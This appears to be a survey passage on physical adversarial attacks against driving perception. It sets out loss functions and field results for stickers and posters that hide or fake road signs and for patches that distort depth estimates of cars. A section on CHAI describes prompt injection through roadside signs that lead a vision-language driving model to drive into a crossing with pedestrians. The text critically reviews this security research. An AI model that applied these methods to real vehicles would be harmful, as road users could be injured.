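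The first two penalties come from face recognition. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) printed patterned spectacle frames that made a network mistake the wearer for someone else. When they altered whole faces digitally, an average change of 1.7 per pixel was enough to fool the network. Printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, which would have hidden such a small change.

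Their smoothness term is the total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$TV(p) = \sum_{k} \sqrt{h_k^2 + v_k^2}$$

where $h_k$ is the difference in value between pixel $k$ and the next pixel in its row, and $v_k$ is the difference between pixel $k$ and the next pixel in its column.

Black and white stripes one pixel wide have about four times the total variation of stripes four pixels wide. From a distance, the camera blends the narrow stripes into grey but can still resolve the wide ones. Minimising total variation therefore favours shapes that remain visible after blurring, but it tends to remove fine detail that could strengthen the attack at close range. It may also make a patch look more natural, since real surfaces mostly change colour gradually.

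The non-printability score penalises colours that the printer can't produce. For a single pixel of colour $\hat{p}$, it multiplies the distances to all colours $c$ in the printable set $C$, and the total is the sum over all pixels:

$$NPS(\hat{p}) = \prod_{c \in C} |\hat{p} - c|$$

A pixel's penalty is the product of its distances from each printable colour, so it is zero when the pixel matches one of them. If a printer can produce only three shades of grey, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a pixel of 0.5 scores 0, while a pixel of 1.0 scores 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045. Sharif and colleagues found the printable set by printing a colour chart and photographing it. The penalty leaves the attacker with fewer colours, and the set measured from the chart applies only to that printer and camera.

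Athalye and colleagues instead included random colour errors among the transformations, because their 3D prints varied in colour from one copy to the next. A pattern that works despite these errors has to change the surface more strongly. They expected that more accurate printing, or a better model of the printer, would have allowed a subtler pattern.

### What inconspicuousness costs

The simplest way to disguise the pattern is to add a penalty on the size of the change, $\lambda \lVert m \cdot \delta \rVert$, where $\delta$ is the difference from the original surface. When Eykholt and colleagues raised this penalty to keep changes to a right-turn sign subtle, the classifier gave the intended wrong label in 73% of stationary photographs, compared with 100% for their stop-sign poster. The two signs differ in other ways, so the penalty may not explain the whole gap.

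A style loss allows large changes as long as they look like something ordinary. Cheng and colleagues used a second neural network to compare the patch with a reference picture, such as one of a rusty or dirty surface, and penalised differences in texture and colour. They then varied the weight of this penalty while keeping the patch's position fixed. The table also gives the affected ratio, which is the share of the car's pixels with a depth error of at least 10 metres, and a standard measure of similarity between the patch and the reference picture, where 1 means identical.

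| Style weight | Mean depth error | Affected ratio | Similarity to reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.09 m | 37.3% | 0.108 |
| 1 | 7.69 m | 24.6% | 0.575 |
| 10 | 1.44 m | 0.3% | 0.924 |
| 100 | 0.65 m | 0.1% | 0.993 |

As the weight rose from 0.1 to 10, the patch went from barely resembling the reference to matching it closely, and the attack lost 87% of its effect. Cheng and colleagues chose a weight of 1 as a compromise. The errors in this test can be compared only with each other, because the same weight gave an error of 16.84 metres in their main test. The similarity score also doesn't measure whether a passer-by would become suspicious. A passer-by may take a patch for a sticker even if it looks nothing like the reference, or may find a perfect rust stain odd because it is on a new car.

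A pattern is harder to disguise when it has to work across a wider range of views. Athalye and colleagues found that resisting rotation alone takes a smaller change than resisting rotation, shifting and rescaling together. Disguise is harder still on traffic signs because, as Wei and colleagues point out, their plain, uniform design makes any addition stand out. Gilmer and colleagues called the RP2 stop signs "far from subtle", and *ShapeShifter* (2018), an attack on Faster R-CNN, describes its patterns as "overt". Its creators expected people to notice the changes but still recognise a stop sign.

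### From classifiers to detectors

EOT and RP2 had shown that a pattern could survive changes of view, but only against classifiers. RP2's black and white stickers made a classifier label a stop sign as a 45 mph limit in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a car driving towards it. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos from the RP2 work. Both found the altered signs about as well as real ones (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, 2017).

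Lu and colleagues argued that the pattern fooled a classifier but not a detector because of cropping. Eykholt and colleagues had cut the sign out of each frame by hand and resized it before passing it to the classifier. This made distant and near signs the same size and removed much of the effect of the viewing angle, so the pattern never had to survive those changes in full. A detector has to find the sign itself, and its boxes are rarely exact, so the pattern appears in a slightly different place in each box, which may disrupt it. Lu and colleagues left open the possibility that a physical pattern could fool a detector, but said nobody had yet produced evidence of one that did.

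Eykholt and colleagues replied that they had set out to attack only classifiers, but they also repeated the test with partly random crops. With these crops, one classifier gave the intended wrong label 70% of the time, down from 100%, and the other 60%, down from 80%. They gave any wrong label 90% and 100% of the time, respectively. Careful cropping therefore accounted for some of the attack's original success, but not all of it.

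By December, both teams had attacked detectors successfully. Eykholt's team reported its first results against YOLO in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017). Three of the four sceptics, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, published their own attack in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017). They filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and minimised the average stop-sign score over frames from 12 of the videos, which is essentially the idea behind EOT.

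A tiny change was enough to fool the detector in a single image, but a pattern meant to work across many views had to alter the sign drastically, even when the team added a penalty on the size of the change. When the team blurred the images by halving their resolution and then restoring it, Faster R-CNN detected the sign again in all ten single-image attacks, but in only 8 of 110 frames with one of the multi-view patterns.

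All three multi-view patterns worked reliably as digital images. When printed, the two milder ones fooled Faster R-CNN only occasionally. The brighter version of the most extreme pattern hid the sign in 34 of 35 frames with trees behind it, but Faster R-CNN detected the same sign in 22 of 24 close-range frames against the sky. Patterns confined to small stickers mostly failed.

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) extended RP2 by adding random changes of position, size and perspective, and by replacing the penalty on the size of the perturbation with a smoothness term. Outdoors, YOLO v2 failed to recognise the stop sign in 72.5% of frames with a full poster and 63.5% with stickers.

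Lu's team was right that single-view patterns fail on the road, and that a pattern's success against a classifier with hand-cropped images is weak evidence that it will fool a detector. Within the year, new attacks, some by the team's own members, refuted its suggestion that adversarial signs might remain a curiosity, but these attacks were conspicuous and worked only under some conditions. The 2018 stickers were effective up to about 9 metres from the sign, a distance that a car at 25 mph covers in 0.8 seconds, and Eykholt and colleagues left tests from moving vehicles to later work. Even within that range, YOLO recognised the sign in more than a third of the frames.

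## Patches and posters against traffic sign recognition

By the end of 2017, printed patterns had fooled sign classifiers and, under favourable conditions, detectors. Over the next five years, researchers made patterns that worked from farther away, in different weather and for more of a car's approach. In the tests below, they usually had full access to the target model when they computed a pattern. They filmed the printed pattern with a phone or another ordinary camera and ran the video through the model afterwards.

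### Changing the label of a cropped sign

Eykholt and colleagues tested RP2 on two small classifiers they had trained themselves. LISA-CNN distinguishes the 17 most common signs in a dataset of US road signs and had 91% accuracy on its test images. GTSRB-CNN had 95.7% accuracy. The team trained it on German signs but replaced the stop signs with US ones because they had no German stop signs to use outdoors.

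The team made three designs for a stop sign. One was a poster with a faint pattern over the whole face. The other two were sets of stickers for a real sign, one resembling "LOVE" and "HATE" graffiti and the other black-and-white abstract art. For the stationary test, they photographed each design from 15 positions, 1.5 to 12 metres away and at angles of up to 60°. A photograph counted as a success only if the classifier read an unaltered sign correctly from the same position, so a bad viewpoint alone could not produce a success.

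LISA-CNN classified the sign as a 45 mph limit from all 15 positions with the poster and with the abstract stickers, and from 10 positions with the graffiti. The five positions where the graffiti attack failed were all within about 3 metres of the sign. The abstract stickers were also weakest at close range, where the 45 mph label sometimes scored only 0.37, against 0.31 for the next label. A different set of abstract stickers made GTSRB-CNN predict an 80 km/h limit from 12 of the 15 positions.

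In the moving test, a phone filmed the sign from a car approaching from about 76 metres away at up to 20 mph. The team classified every tenth frame because it expected a car's computer to skip frames too. The poster worked in every sampled frame, while the abstract stickers failed in some. The stickers for GTSRB-CNN worked in 87.5% of the sampled frames.

Because the classifiers received hand-cropped signs, these tests can only show misclassification. *Rogue Signs* (2018) instead altered advertisements and harmless signs until a classifier classified them as traffic signs. It reports success rates above 95% in simulation and with printed samples. In a car, however, the classifier would receive the advertisement only if an earlier step had picked it out as a possible sign.

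### Suppressing every box

A detector has many more outputs for the attacker to control. YOLO v2, which Eykholt and colleagues attacked next, divides the image into 19 × 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 in total. For each box, it estimates the probability that the box contains any object and the probability of each of 80 object types. It multiplies the first probability by the largest of the 80 and drops the box if the product is below a threshold. The detector still reports a stop sign if one box that predicts it stays above the threshold, even if the attack suppresses the other 1,804.

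As the car approaches, the sign also grows and moves across the detector's grid, so different cells, which use different weights, become responsible for predicting its bounding box. In the first trials, patterns failed when the sign moved from its original position in the image. The detector version of RP2 therefore places and rotates the sign at random during optimisation.

The loss had to change as well. Against a classifier, it compares a single list of class probabilities with the label the attacker wants. To hide a sign from YOLO v2, Eykholt and colleagues used

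$$J_d(x, y) = \max_{s,\,b} \; P(s, b, y)$$

where $P(s, b, y)$ is the probability of class $y$, here "stop sign", in box $b$ of cell $s$. Each optimisation step lowers the highest probability anywhere in the image. When another box takes the lead, the next step works on that one.

Indoors, YOLO v2 missed the stop sign in 85.6% of frames with a full poster and 85.0% with two horizontal stickers. Both rates fell outdoors, more sharply for the stickers. The stickers did especially badly when the sign was partly out of view, because the camera then lost much of their pattern, whereas any visible part of the poster still showed some of its pattern. The team counted every frame without a detected stop sign as a success, even if YOLO v2 would have missed an ordinary sign in that frame.

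Eykholt and colleagues also tried an appearing attack. Its loss first raises a box's confidence that it contains an object to 0.2, then raises the probability of "stop sign". The detector's threshold for the product of these two values is 0.1, so a probability of 0.5 is enough to reach it. Stickers on a cupboard and an office wall, filmed from no more than 3 metres away, made YOLO v2 report stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The team called these results preliminary.

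*ShapeShifter* attacked the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN. One sign can fall within many of the overlapping regions that its first stage proposes, so the attack minimises the average loss over all $m$ of them:

$$\min_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L_i(x', y')\right] + c\,\lVert x' - x \rVert^2$$

Here $L_i$ measures how far the label of region $i$ is from the attacker's chosen label $y'$, and $c$ sets the penalty for changing the original sign $x$. The network also discards redundant regions, a yes-or-no step that has no useful gradient. The attack therefore runs the first stage normally, treats the surviving regions as fixed, and computes the gradient only through the second stage. It repeats this at every step because changing the pattern can change the regions.

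The attack altered only the red part of the stop sign and left the white letters intact, so people could still read it. One pattern was designed to get the sign labelled "person", another "sports ball", and a third any wrong label. From 15 indoor positions up to 12 metres away, the "person" pattern produced its target label 87% of the time and the "sports ball" pattern 40%. A subtler "person" pattern succeeded only 13% of the time.

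For the outdoor test, a car drove towards the signs in a parking lot at 5 to 15 mph, starting about 60 metres away. A real stop sign stood beside each altered one as a control. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame, so distance or poor video cannot explain the misses. Of 405 frames with the "person" pattern, the detector labelled the altered sign a person in 190 and a stop sign in one, and did not detect it in the other 214. It never labelled the signs with the other two patterns as stop signs. With the third pattern, it did not detect the altered sign in 361 of 367 frames.

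The patterns therefore hid the stop sign far more reliably than they produced a chosen label. The labels came from a general-purpose detector, and *ShapeShifter* questions whether a safety-critical system would need to detect sports balls. A detector trained only on traffic signs would not have that label. A car that mistook the sign for a person might also slow down, which would partly defeat the attack.

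### Keeping the effect from far to near

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, extended the tested range to 25 metres for stickers that covered only 20% to 25% of a stop sign. They optimised the stickers to change the detector's internal features as well as its final scores. Their loss for hiding a sign was

$$\alpha\, C + \beta\, p + \frac{c}{\lVert v - v' \rVert^2}$$

where $C$ is the detector's confidence that the box contains an object and $p$ is the probability of "stop sign". The vectors $v$ and $v'$ summarise the features that selected middle layers compute for the unaltered and altered sign. The last term shrinks as the two sets of features move apart, so it favours patterns that disrupt recognition early in the network. When the camera faced the sign directly, this term raised the average success against YOLO v3 from 53% to 60% over distances of 5 to 25 metres.

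Realistic backgrounds made a bigger difference. When Zhao and colleagues optimised the pattern using signs pasted at plausible positions in street photographs instead of onto random backgrounds, average success rose from 31% to 53% against YOLO v3 and from 43% to 67% against Faster R-CNN. Detectors learn what usually surrounds an object, and the team found that a stop sign on a pole was harder to hide than one without. Outdoors, YOLO v3 missed the bare sign in 76.6% of frames but the sign on a pole in only 53%. Indoors, the rates were 100% and 92.4%. A laboratory test with a bare sign can greatly overstate how well a pattern works on a street.

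For appearing attacks, Zhao and colleagues put one pattern inside another. YOLO v3 searches for large, medium and small objects separately, and a detection in any of the three searches is enough. The team always targeted the small-object search, which uses fewer pixels and is easier to fool. From far away, the whole 60-centimetre poster looks like a small object. Close up, the poster is too big for that search, but the pattern at its centre is still small enough.

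For a camera with a focal length of 720 pixels, the whole poster is about 17 pixels wide at 25 metres, and a 15-centimetre square at its centre is about 18 pixels wide at 6 metres. The optimisation therefore updates the entire poster when it appears small and only the centre when it appears large. At 25 metres the central square is only about 4 pixels wide, so its details should hardly affect the pattern the camera sees from that distance.

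On a cloudy day, the poster made YOLO v3 detect a stop sign in more than 98% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, even from 60° to the side. Seen from the front, it worked in more than 80% of frames at all distances up to 25 metres. In sunshine, success fell quickly beyond 15 metres, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to reflections. The hiding stickers worked better from farther away. Averaged over four angles, they succeeded in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres but only 70% at 10 to 15 metres, because the detector recognises a closer sign more easily.

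Zhao and colleagues argue that a car that first detects a stop sign at 10 metres may not be able to stop in time. That is true at 50 km/h, where braking takes about 16 metres, but at 30 km/h it takes only about 6. An attack that loses its effect at close range is less effective against a car that uses spatial memorisation and only displays signs, because a late detection can still bring up the correct icon.

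In road tests, the team started 25 metres from the sign and drove at 6 or 30 km/h, either straight past it or turning left at a crossroads. The stickers hid the sign in 60% to 75% of frames, and the poster caused a false stop sign detection in 63% to 81%. The hiding attack's success rate was only 3 to 4 percentage points lower at 30 km/h. But a passenger pointed the camera at the sign while filming, whereas a car's own camera is fixed and may show the sign smaller or closer to the edge of the image.

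The team also reported the success rate over the best 100 consecutive frames in each video, because clustered successes are more likely to affect the car than scattered ones. Outdoors, most hiding stickers that imitated logos, objects or lettering fooled YOLO v3 in just over half to three quarters of all frames, but in at least 93% of the best 100. Red stickers, meant to blend in with the sign, worked in only about 30% of frames overall.

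### Light, weather and mounting height

The detectors in these tests recognized 80 object types, and the stop sign was only one of them. In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022) attacked a detector closer to a car's sign recognition, a YOLO v5 model trained on 50 types of Chinese traffic sign. They altered a 40 km/h speed-limit sign to hide it from the detector, to make the detector give it any wrong label, or to make the detector read it as 60 km/h. In a fourth attack, they turned a blank image into a pattern that the detector would read as a 5 km/h limit.

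YOLO v5 predicts 25,200 boxes for a 640 × 640 pixel image, but most contain other things or only part of the sign. For the hiding attack, Jia and colleagues kept the boxes that overlapped the sign well and optimised against the ten with the highest confidence. The main term in their loss averages $1/(1-P)$ over these boxes, where $P$ is the confidence that a box contains an object. A box with a confidence of 0.9 contributes 10 and one with 0.5 contributes only 2, so the optimisation concentrates on the boxes most likely to reveal the sign.

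The other goals need different losses. To produce a wrong label, the pattern has to keep $P$ high while lowering the probability of the correct label. To make a 40 sign read as a 60, it must also raise the probability of "60" and lower that of every other label. Jia and colleagues argue that hiding a sign is easier than imitating a particular one, since hiding only requires removing features. They also added blur and lower resolution to the random changes used in EOT, to imitate a shaking camera and a distant sign.

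They had the signs made to the material and size specifications of real ones, then recorded more than 100,000 frames in sunshine, under cloud and at night, from up to 30 metres away and at angles of up to 60° on either side. At night, all four attacks reached success rates of almost 100% at some combination of distance and angle, but none did so at every combination. Reflected light was the main problem. The "60" pattern almost always failed within 10 metres, and the hiding pattern succeeded less than 70% of the time at 10 to 15 metres when seen roughly head-on. By day, the fake 5 km/h sign almost always failed beyond 25 metres.

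Mounting height also affected the success rate. When the team raised the sign from 1.5 to 5.5 metres, the attack's success in making the detector read 60 rose from 54% to 96% from 20 to 25 metres away, but fell by 45% within 10 metres. The attacker cannot choose the height of an existing sign, so a pattern that works well on a test stand may do much worse at the intended site.

In the driving test, a car passed the signs at 20 to 30 km/h on a sunny day. The hiding attack worked in 96.5% of frames, the "60" pattern in 92.9%, the pattern meant to cause any wrong label in 90.5% and the fake sign in 60.5%. Jia and colleagues also report that a 2021 car did not display the correct limit after passing two of their altered signs. They call this the first physical attack on a production-grade detector in a real car, though *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already reported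 fooling a commercial car's sign classifier.

The table gives the main outdoor result of each study.

| Study | Target model | Goal | Start of approach | Outdoor conditions | Frame-level success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, RP2 for classifiers | LISA-CNN, hand-cropped signs | Stop sign read as 45 mph limit | 76 m | Car at up to 20 mph | 100% poster, 84.8% stickers |
| Eykholt and colleagues, RP2 for detectors | YOLO v2 | Hide stop sign | 9 m | No driving test | 72.5% poster, 63.5% stickers |
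| *ShapeShifter* | Faster R-CNN | Stop sign read as person or sports ball | 60 m | Parking lot, 5–15 mph | Chosen label 47% and 36%; stop sign missed in at least 99% |
| Zhao and colleagues | YOLO v3 | Hide or fake stop sign | 25 m | Sunny road, 6 and 30 km/h | 60–75% hiding, 63–81% appearing |
| Jia and colleagues | YOLO v5 | Hide 40 km/h sign, misread it, or fake a 5 km/h sign | 30 m | Sunny road, 20–30 km/h | 96.5% hiding, 90.5% any wrong label, 92.9% read as 60, 60.5% appearing |

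These rates do not show which method is best. *ShapeShifter* could change the whole red area of the sign, while Zhao and colleagues changed at most a quarter of its face. The approaches to the sign also start at different distances, and a long approach contains many frames in which the sign is small and easy to hide. None of the rates accounts for tracking or memory, so an attack that works in 75% of frames may still leave a system that uses them enough correct frames to recognise the sign.

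### Sign patterns from 2025

Some newer attacks are designed to be easier to use or harder to notice. In *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, Etim and Szefer (2025) looked for a plain black or white rectangle that would work in the same position on any sign, so that an attacker could reuse one sticker without calculating a new pattern for each sign.

One sticker attack used Google Street View pictures of a stop, a yield and a merge sign. A program tried rectangles of different sizes at every position in the area common to all three signs and kept the position with the highest average confidence in a wrong label. The search needs only the classifier's outputs, not its weights. The best single black sticker measured 40% by 50% of the sign's size and produced wrong labels with an average confidence above 80%, compared with about 42% for the best white one. LISA-CNN most often gave "pedestrian crossing"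 as the wrong label.

The evidence for a universal sticker is weak. Etim and Szefer chose the position and measured success on the same three images, so they did not test whether the sticker works on other signs. They added it digitally and tested only LISA-CNN, the same small classifier that RP2 had fooled years earlier. A black rectangle of that size also covers much of the sign, so some of the errors may come from missing information.

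*The Outline of Deception* leaves the sign's symbol visible and puts the pattern in a narrow ring around the sign's edge. Segmentation software finds the outline. The ring's width is 4% of the image's shorter side, so it covers less than 10% of the image on average. A second neural network generates the pattern. Its loss rewards a lower classifier score for the correct sign, averaged over four random changes of angle, size, brightness and contrast, and penalises colours and textures that differ from the sign's.

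The optimisation matches colour before texture, because people hardly notice differences in texture between areas of very different colours. It allows an average colour difference of up to 12 on a standard scale. According to the paper, differences of 10 or more on that scale are clearly noticeable, so the ring can still be noticeable. The paper measures stealth with image-similarity scores instead of human judgements.

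On digital images, the attack reached peak success rates of 80% to 92% against four classifiers. For the physical test, the team printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, straight on and from 15° to either side. They cropped the photographs before classification. The attack succeeded in 78.3% of cases against the classifier it was computed for, with lower rates at greater distances.

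If the printed sign was 20 centimetres wide, a photograph from 1.5 metres corresponds to a view of a 60-centimetre sign from 4.5 metres. At 25 mph, a car covers that distance in 0.4 seconds. The test therefore provides little evidence about most of an approach, and because of the cropping it has the same weakness that Lu and colleagues found in RP2 in 2017. The ring might work worse on a detector, which has to find the sign itself, or better, since it changes the edge between the sign and its background.

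Text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions, can also produce the patterns. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* uses one for appearing attacks.

### Signs that give instructions

An attacker may not need a computed pattern if the driving software understands written language. Some research systems use a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text as input and outputs text. In DriveLM, for example, the model answers a series of questions, including what is ahead and whether there is a pedestrian, before the system chooses an action. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) showed that a readable sign held up beside the road can change that choice.

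One part of the model converts the camera image into lists of numbers, and another converts the operator's written instructions into numbers of the same kind. A language model then processes both together, so it may follow words on a sign as an instruction instead of treating them as part of the scene. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

Holding up a sign with an arbitrary command is not enough to fool the driving system. In one example, with pedestrians crossing in front of the car, DriveLM, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, correctly stopped when an attacker held up a sign reading "Go Onward" or "Proceed". After Burbano and colleagues changed the colours of the "Proceed" sign but not its text, DriveLM chose to drive on.

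Their method therefore searches for the sign's wording and appearance, including its colour, font, size and position. It uses another language model to build a dictionary of possible commands, then looks for a combination that works across several images of the scene. As in EOT, it uses several images because the attacker doesn't know exactly which image the car will record. The attacker doesn't need access to the weights, but must be able to query the target model or a copy of it and must know the general instructions its operator gives it.

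The attack succeeded in up to 81.8% of cases against DriveLM and at least 87% in the best tests with a real robotic vehicle. It also worked with signs in Chinese, Spanish and mixed Spanish and English. The vehicle tests show that the attack works through a real camera and in changing light, but the experiments did not include production cars.

An optimised patch against YOLO depends on details of colour and shape that blur, glare or a poor printer can destroy. A written command has to stay legible, and large letters are designed to be read at a distance, but it must also appear in a form that the model will follow. A detector like YOLO v5 only assigns boxes and labels and cannot interpret text as a command, so the attack requires a model that reads language and can influence the car's actions.

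People can read the sign too. A driver who sees "Proceed" beside a crossing full of pedestrians would ignore it, and a witness could describe it to the police. Burbano and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use a removable display and delete the message afterwards. Without one, the sign is about as conspicuous as an ordinary fake road sign, but the attacker can use it to instruct a vehicle to do things that no standard road sign covers.

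## Patches and textures against monocular depth estimation

Since 2020, researchers have used printed patches, textures that cover a whole car and patterns on the road to shift the distances that depth networks estimate. They usually had full access to the target network, most often Monodepth2. Their physical tests range from a few photographs to a drive behind a real car, and some papers on physical attacks report no test of a printed attack.

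### Pushing inverse depth towards zero

To make a vehicle seem farther away, Cheng and colleagues drive the network's inverse depth towards zero across the vehicle's pixels. Their depth loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{t,R}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{M_i}{D_i}\right)^2\right]$$

where $D_i$ is the estimated depth at pixel $i$, $N$ is the number of pixels in the image, and the mask $M_i$ is 1 on the vehicle and 0 elsewhere. As in other attacks that use expectation over transformation, $\mathbb{E}$ averages over random changes $t$ to the vehicle's appearance and random street scenes $R$.

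The first few metres of depth error reduce this loss the most. A pixel that the network places at 7 metres adds 1/49 to the sum. Raising its predicted depth to 14 metres removes 75% of that amount, and going from 14 to 28 metres removes only another 19% of the original amount.

The mask covers the whole vehicle, although the attacker can change only the pixels under the patch. This works because the network uses a wide area of the image to estimate the depth at each pixel, so a patch can also affect its surroundings. Cheng and colleagues compared their whole-vehicle loss with one that counts only the pixels under the patch. With the patch fixed in the best of nine regions on a car's rear, the whole-vehicle loss raised the average error from 8.47 to 14.95 metres. Optimising the patch's position increased the error further with the whole-vehicle loss but reduced it to 6.38 metres with the patch-only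 loss, because the patch-only loss contains no information about the rest of the car.

These figures are mean depth errors. If $D_i$ is the estimate for the unaltered scene and $D'_i$ the estimate under attack, the mean depth error $E_d$ and the affected ratio $R_a$ are

$$E_d = \frac{\sum_i M_i\,|D'_i - D_i|}{\sum_i M_i} \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_a = \frac{\sum_i M_i\,\mathbf{1}\big[\,|D'_i - D_i| \ge 10\text{ m}\,\big]}{\sum_i M_i}$$

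where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Mean depth error and affected ratio can diverge. An attack that shifts the estimated depth of only 300 of a car's 1,000 pixels by 20 metres has a mean depth error of 6 metres and an affected ratio of 30%. An attack that shifts every pixel's estimated depth by 6 metres has the same mean error but an affected ratio of zero. Scattered errors can destroy the shape that a 3D detector relies on, while a uniform shift preserves the shape but puts the car at the wrong distance.

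Both measures compare the estimate with $D_i$, the network's own output for the unaltered scene, rather than with the true distance. They also ignore the direction of the error, so a car that seems 6 metres too near scores the same as one that seems 6 metres too far.

### The first printed patch

By their own account, Yamanaka and colleagues were the first to attack a depth network in real scenes. Their patch was not meant for a particular vehicle. It was supposed to appear at a fixed distance $d_t$ wherever someone put it, so the loss counts only the pixels in the patch region $P$:

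$$L_{\text{depth}} = \sum_{i \in P} |d_t - D_i|$$

The team computed patches for target distances of 3 and 150 metres. It attacked two networks trained on KITTI driving images. Guo and colleagues had trained one to imitate a two-camera depth network, and Lee and colleagues had trained the other on measured depth. Some patches targeted a single network, and others targeted both by adding the two losses.

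In the physical test, Yamanaka and colleagues placed printed patches in real scenes and photographed them. They show the resulting depth maps but give no error figures, so the evidence is visual. Against Guo's network, a patch with a target depth of 150 metres worked both upright and tilted 15 degrees to either side. Against Lee's network, a 150-metre patch had almost no effect near the bottom of the image but came closer to the intended result near the top.

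Yamanaka and colleagues attribute this to the patch's vertical position, because Lee's network tends to estimate small distances for pixels near the bottom of the image. Van Dijk and de Croon had found that MonoDepth also relies on vertical position. An attacker who sticks a patch low on a nearby car may therefore have to overcome a strong cue that the car is close.

The photographs also show that a patch's effect is hard to judge from its appearance. The 150-metre patch computed for Lee's network looked much like the one computed for both Lee's and Guo's networks. The second patch fooled Guo's network, but the first had little effect on it.

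The errors stayed close to the patch. In digital images, Yamanaka and colleagues calculated which parts of the scene influenced Guo's depth estimate for the patch region. Adding a patch made the estimate depend mostly on the patch itself instead of a wide area around the region. If a small patch of this kind were on the back of a van, the estimated distance would still be correct for much of the van, and a 3D detector might still find it.

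### A patch on a moving car

Cheng and colleagues wanted a small patch to distort the estimated depth of the whole vehicle. They first tested it digitally in 100 KITTI scenes, with the target object 7 metres from the camera. They give 7 metres as the braking distance at 25 mph, so a driver at that speed would have to brake hard and would have no time to react.

A patch covering one ninth of a car's rear caused mean depth errors of 16.84 metres on Monodepth2, 15.23 metres on DepthHints and 6.31 metres on ManyDepth. ManyDepth uses several video frames, which may make it less vulnerable, although this explanation was not tested. Patches caused errors of 10 to 14 metres on a pedestrian and 4 to 8 metres on a traffic barrier.

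The team then converted the depth maps into point clouds, the pseudo-lidar method, and ran PointPillars, a 3D object detector made for lidar data. It detected the unaltered car in all 100 scenes. With the patch, it missed the car in 95% of scenes with Monodepth2, 93% with DepthHints and 98% with ManyDepth. ManyDepth had the smallest depth error but the highest miss rate, so average error in metres seems to be a poor predictor of whether a detector will miss the car, perhaps because damage to the car's shape matters more.

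For the road test, Cheng and colleagues photographed the rear of a 2016 BMW X1, computed a patch for it using Monodepth2, and stuck the printed patch onto the optimised region. A second car followed 7 to 10 metres behind, with an iPhone 11 recording the view ahead. They drove each of three routes once without the patch and then once with it. The routes included turns and straight stretches, with varying shadows and sun direction. The team analysed five frames per second.

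| Route | Depth error without patch | Depth error with patch | Car detected without patch | Car detected with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 m | 6.73 m | 98.32% of frames | 9.62% of frames |
| 2 | 0.77 m | 8.92 m | 85.92% | 2.70% |
| 3 | 0.62 m | 7.68 m | 86.57% | 2.49% |
| All | 0.64 m | 7.77 m | 90.70% | 5.16% |

In the road test, unlike in the digital tests, Cheng and colleagues used the BMW's real height, its height in the image and the camera's focal length to calculate its distance, then compared the network's estimate with that distance. The error measured without the patch is therefore the network's ordinary error, which was under a metre on every route.

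The effect lasted through more than four minutes of driving. On route 1, the detector found the patched car in 45 frames over 94 seconds, or about once every two seconds if the detections were evenly spaced. On routes 2 and 3, it found the car about once every eight seconds. Ordinary tracking typically retains an object for less than three seconds after detection fails, so it might cover many of the gaps on route 1 but few on the other two.

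The test does not show that the patch would fool a production car. The attack was white-box, and patches computed on one of the three networks often lost much of their effect on another. The team also had to train its own version of PointPillars, because the original is designed for real lidar data and does not work directly on pseudo-lidar. It trained this version on Monodepth2's normal point clouds, which did not prepare the detector for the distorted shapes that the patch produced when it attacked Monodepth2. The detector was not unusually weak, since its average precision on ordinary cars was 61.04, close to the 63.49 that the team gives for Apollo, Baidu's open driving platform.

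A driving system may also detect vehicles directly in the camera image. Cheng and colleagues concede that such a system could still detect the BMW, but they argue that it would not have the correct distance to the car.

The experiment also lacked a drive with an ordinary sticker of the same size, so the results cannot separate the effect of the computed pattern from that of any unfamiliar object on the car's rear. The difference between the drives was large enough that a plain sticker is unlikely to explain all of it, but the test involved one car, one patch and a short following distance. In the team's digital tests at 7 to 35 metres, the error stayed above 3 metres but shrank with distance.

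### What a six-metre error does to the time gap

Drivers and driving systems often judge following distance as a time gap, the distance to the car ahead divided by their own speed. At 50 km/h, a car covers 13.9 metres per second, so an error of 6 metres adds

$$\frac{6\text{ m}}{13.9\text{ m/s}} \approx 0.43\text{ s}$$

to the apparent gap. If the true distance is 10 metres, the gap is 0.72 seconds, but the system calculates 1.15 seconds.

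A system that tries to keep a two-second gap at this speed needs a distance of 27.8 metres. If it overestimates the distance by 6 metres, it settles at 21.8 metres, a gap of 1.57 seconds. This shorter gap does not cause a crash by itself.

The error is more dangerous when the car ahead brakes. Suppose the true distance is 10 metres and shrinks by 5 metres per second. The cars will collide in 2 seconds if neither changes speed, but the system divides its estimate of 16 metres by that speed and calculates 3.2 seconds. This assumes a constant error, but in Cheng and colleagues' digital tests the error grew as the distance shrank. The estimated gap would then close more slowly than the real one, so a system that relied on the estimate would also underestimate how fast it was approaching the car ahead.

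These figures apply only if the system still detects the car. In most frames of the road test, the detector missed it, so a planner relying on that detector could not have calculated the gap.

### Spreading the error beyond the patch

Two later attacks changed the loss so that a small patch would affect more of the object. In *APARATE*, Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) squared the difference between predicted and target depth under the patch, but not over the rest of the object. On their normalised scale, reducing a difference that is already below one half lowers its square by less than it lowers the difference itself, so changing the predicted depth outside the patch lowers the loss more. They used an object detector to centre the patch on each car or pedestrian in the training images, so one pattern had to work on objects of many sizes and at many distances.

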